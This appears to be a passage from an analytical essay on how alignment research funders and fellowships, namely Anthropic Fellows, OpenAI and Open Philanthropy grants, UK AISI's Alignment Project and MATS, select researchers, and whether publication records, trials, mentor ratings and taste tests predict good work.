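The Anthropic Fellows Program began with a similar measure, as Anthropic wanted every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. By late 2026 more than 200 people had taken part, over 65 percent had published work from the fellowship, and over 35 percent of past fellows had joined Anthropic full-time. TASTE, the study in which ten safety researchers judged proposals, came out of this programme. Applicants don't need a doctorate, machine learning experience or any papers.

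Those results suggest that good mentors can help many people publish, but they don't show whether fellows who arrived with papers did better than those who didn't. Neither Anthropic nor MATS seems to have published this comparison. Two hundred fellows would be enough for a useful comparison. If half had arrived with papers, Anthropic would have a better than 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 75 and 55 percent.

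Job offers would be a better measure of success than papers, because Anthropic makes them after watching people work for four months and bears the consequences of a bad hire. But the staff who decide have usually seen the fellow's CV. Anthropic's mentors also propose the projects, which fellows choose from and help to shape, so an offer is probably better evidence of execution than of problem choice.

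### Grants for people new to alignment

Some funders have looked for researchers from outside the field. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced $10 million for alignment research, in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Applicants needed no alignment experience, and OpenAI said it was actively looking for people new to the subject. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended $15.7 million for alignment projects on deep learning, with many of the recipients at universities. Neither funder seems to have published an assessment of whether newcomers with strong publication records did good alignment work.

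The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs a programme called the Alignment Project. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications. Reviewers judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, then shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and the physicist Eva Silverstein.

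Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that paying recognised talents from other fields to work on alignment would fail, and UK AISI's programme is fairly close to that approach. It isn't a clean test of his prediction, because the researchers chose to apply and reviewers then selected among them. UK AISI has not yet reported results. Its staff also helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their account of how their work would lead to safer AI. This help is sensible if newcomers are weakest at choosing problems, but it will make it harder to tell how much of a project's success came from the researcher's own judgement.

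UK AISI could still test whether publication records predict the quality of funded work. It could count each team's earlier main-conference papers and have alignment researchers rate the finished work without seeing who did it. With 60 projects, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.36. It would probably miss a weaker correlation until later rounds added more projects.

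### Work trials, mentor evaluations and tests

The people MATS interviewed in 2025 want to see candidates work before hiring them. Some suggested four-week trials purely for assessment, which would let an organisation screen four to five times as many people but produce less research. But interviewees also said that three-month fellowships are often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision, so a four-week trial can show little beyond whether someone runs experiments quickly and fits the team. A candidate might debug dozens of problems in that time but would choose a project at most once, and nobody would yet know whether it was a good choice. People with jobs or young children may not be able to take part.

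Mentors see people for longer. The interviewees gave a lot of weight to evaluations from safety researchers whose standards they knew, but little to ordinary academic references, because every professor says their students are brilliant. The interviewees suggested a structured evaluation of each fellow's research taste, execution speed, communication and independence.

Mentors' separate ratings of a fellow may be less informative to an employer than they seem. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor explained 60 to 69 percent of the variance in mentors' four ratings, compared with about 25 percent if the ratings had been unrelated. If every pair of ratings had the same correlation *r*, the factor's share would be (1 + 3*r*)/4, so *r* would be between about 0.47 and 0.59. MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression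 influences every rating, but the same pattern would appear if good researchers tended to be good at everything. An employer who cares about research taste could ask the mentor to describe a time when the fellow changed a project's direction, and what happened next.

In 2026, 393 MATS applicants took a test of research taste in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47 percent of applicants with the top grade and 12 percent of those with the lowest ordinary grade. The test predicted these rankings about as well as the overall score from application materials, and the two scores had a correlation of only 0.03. The test therefore seems to measure something that a CV doesn't. But mentors had chosen to use the test and may have relied on its results when ranking applicants, and the fellowship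 was too recent for MATS to check whether people who did well on the test also did better research.

| Method | What the selector observes | What the selector can't see | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication record | Finished work that passed review | How much help the author had | Towards people with established co-authors |
| Four-week trial | Speed, debugging, teamwork | Whether the person chooses good problems | Towards people who can take a month off |
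| Mentor evaluation | Months of daily work | How the person would do without that mentor | Towards people the mentor likes, and those who found a mentor |
| Test of research taste | Judgement on a problem someone else set | Whether that judgement survives a real project | Towards the test writer's own views |

Relying on direct experience favours people who already know someone in the field. In 2026, mentors ranked 19.6 percent of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2 percent of those who didn't, according to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. Some of that gap probably reflects real ability, since these organisations also choose people carefully. But MATS describes its system as a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisers, advisers choose mentors, and mentors choose fellows, so a blind spot among staff can affect every later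 choice.

The same MATS round shows that personal knowledge and application scores can diverge widely. Of the 23 applicants who had trained with Nanda, 14 failed the screen based on application materials. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors still ranked eight of those 14, about the same share as the five of nine who had passed. Nanda runs a separate selection process, which probably accounts for many of these rankings. He may have seen ability that the screen missed, or may have favoured people he already knew.

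One advantage of publication records is that a researcher who knows nobody in alignment can still submit a paper to anonymous review, although ICLR's limit on newcomers makes this harder. An organisation could make its trials fairer by reserving some places for applicants who meet a minimum standard and choosing among them by lot. It could then check how well papers predict the work of people its usual process turns away. If supervisors rated that work without seeing CVs, about 85 such trials would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between publication records and ratings.
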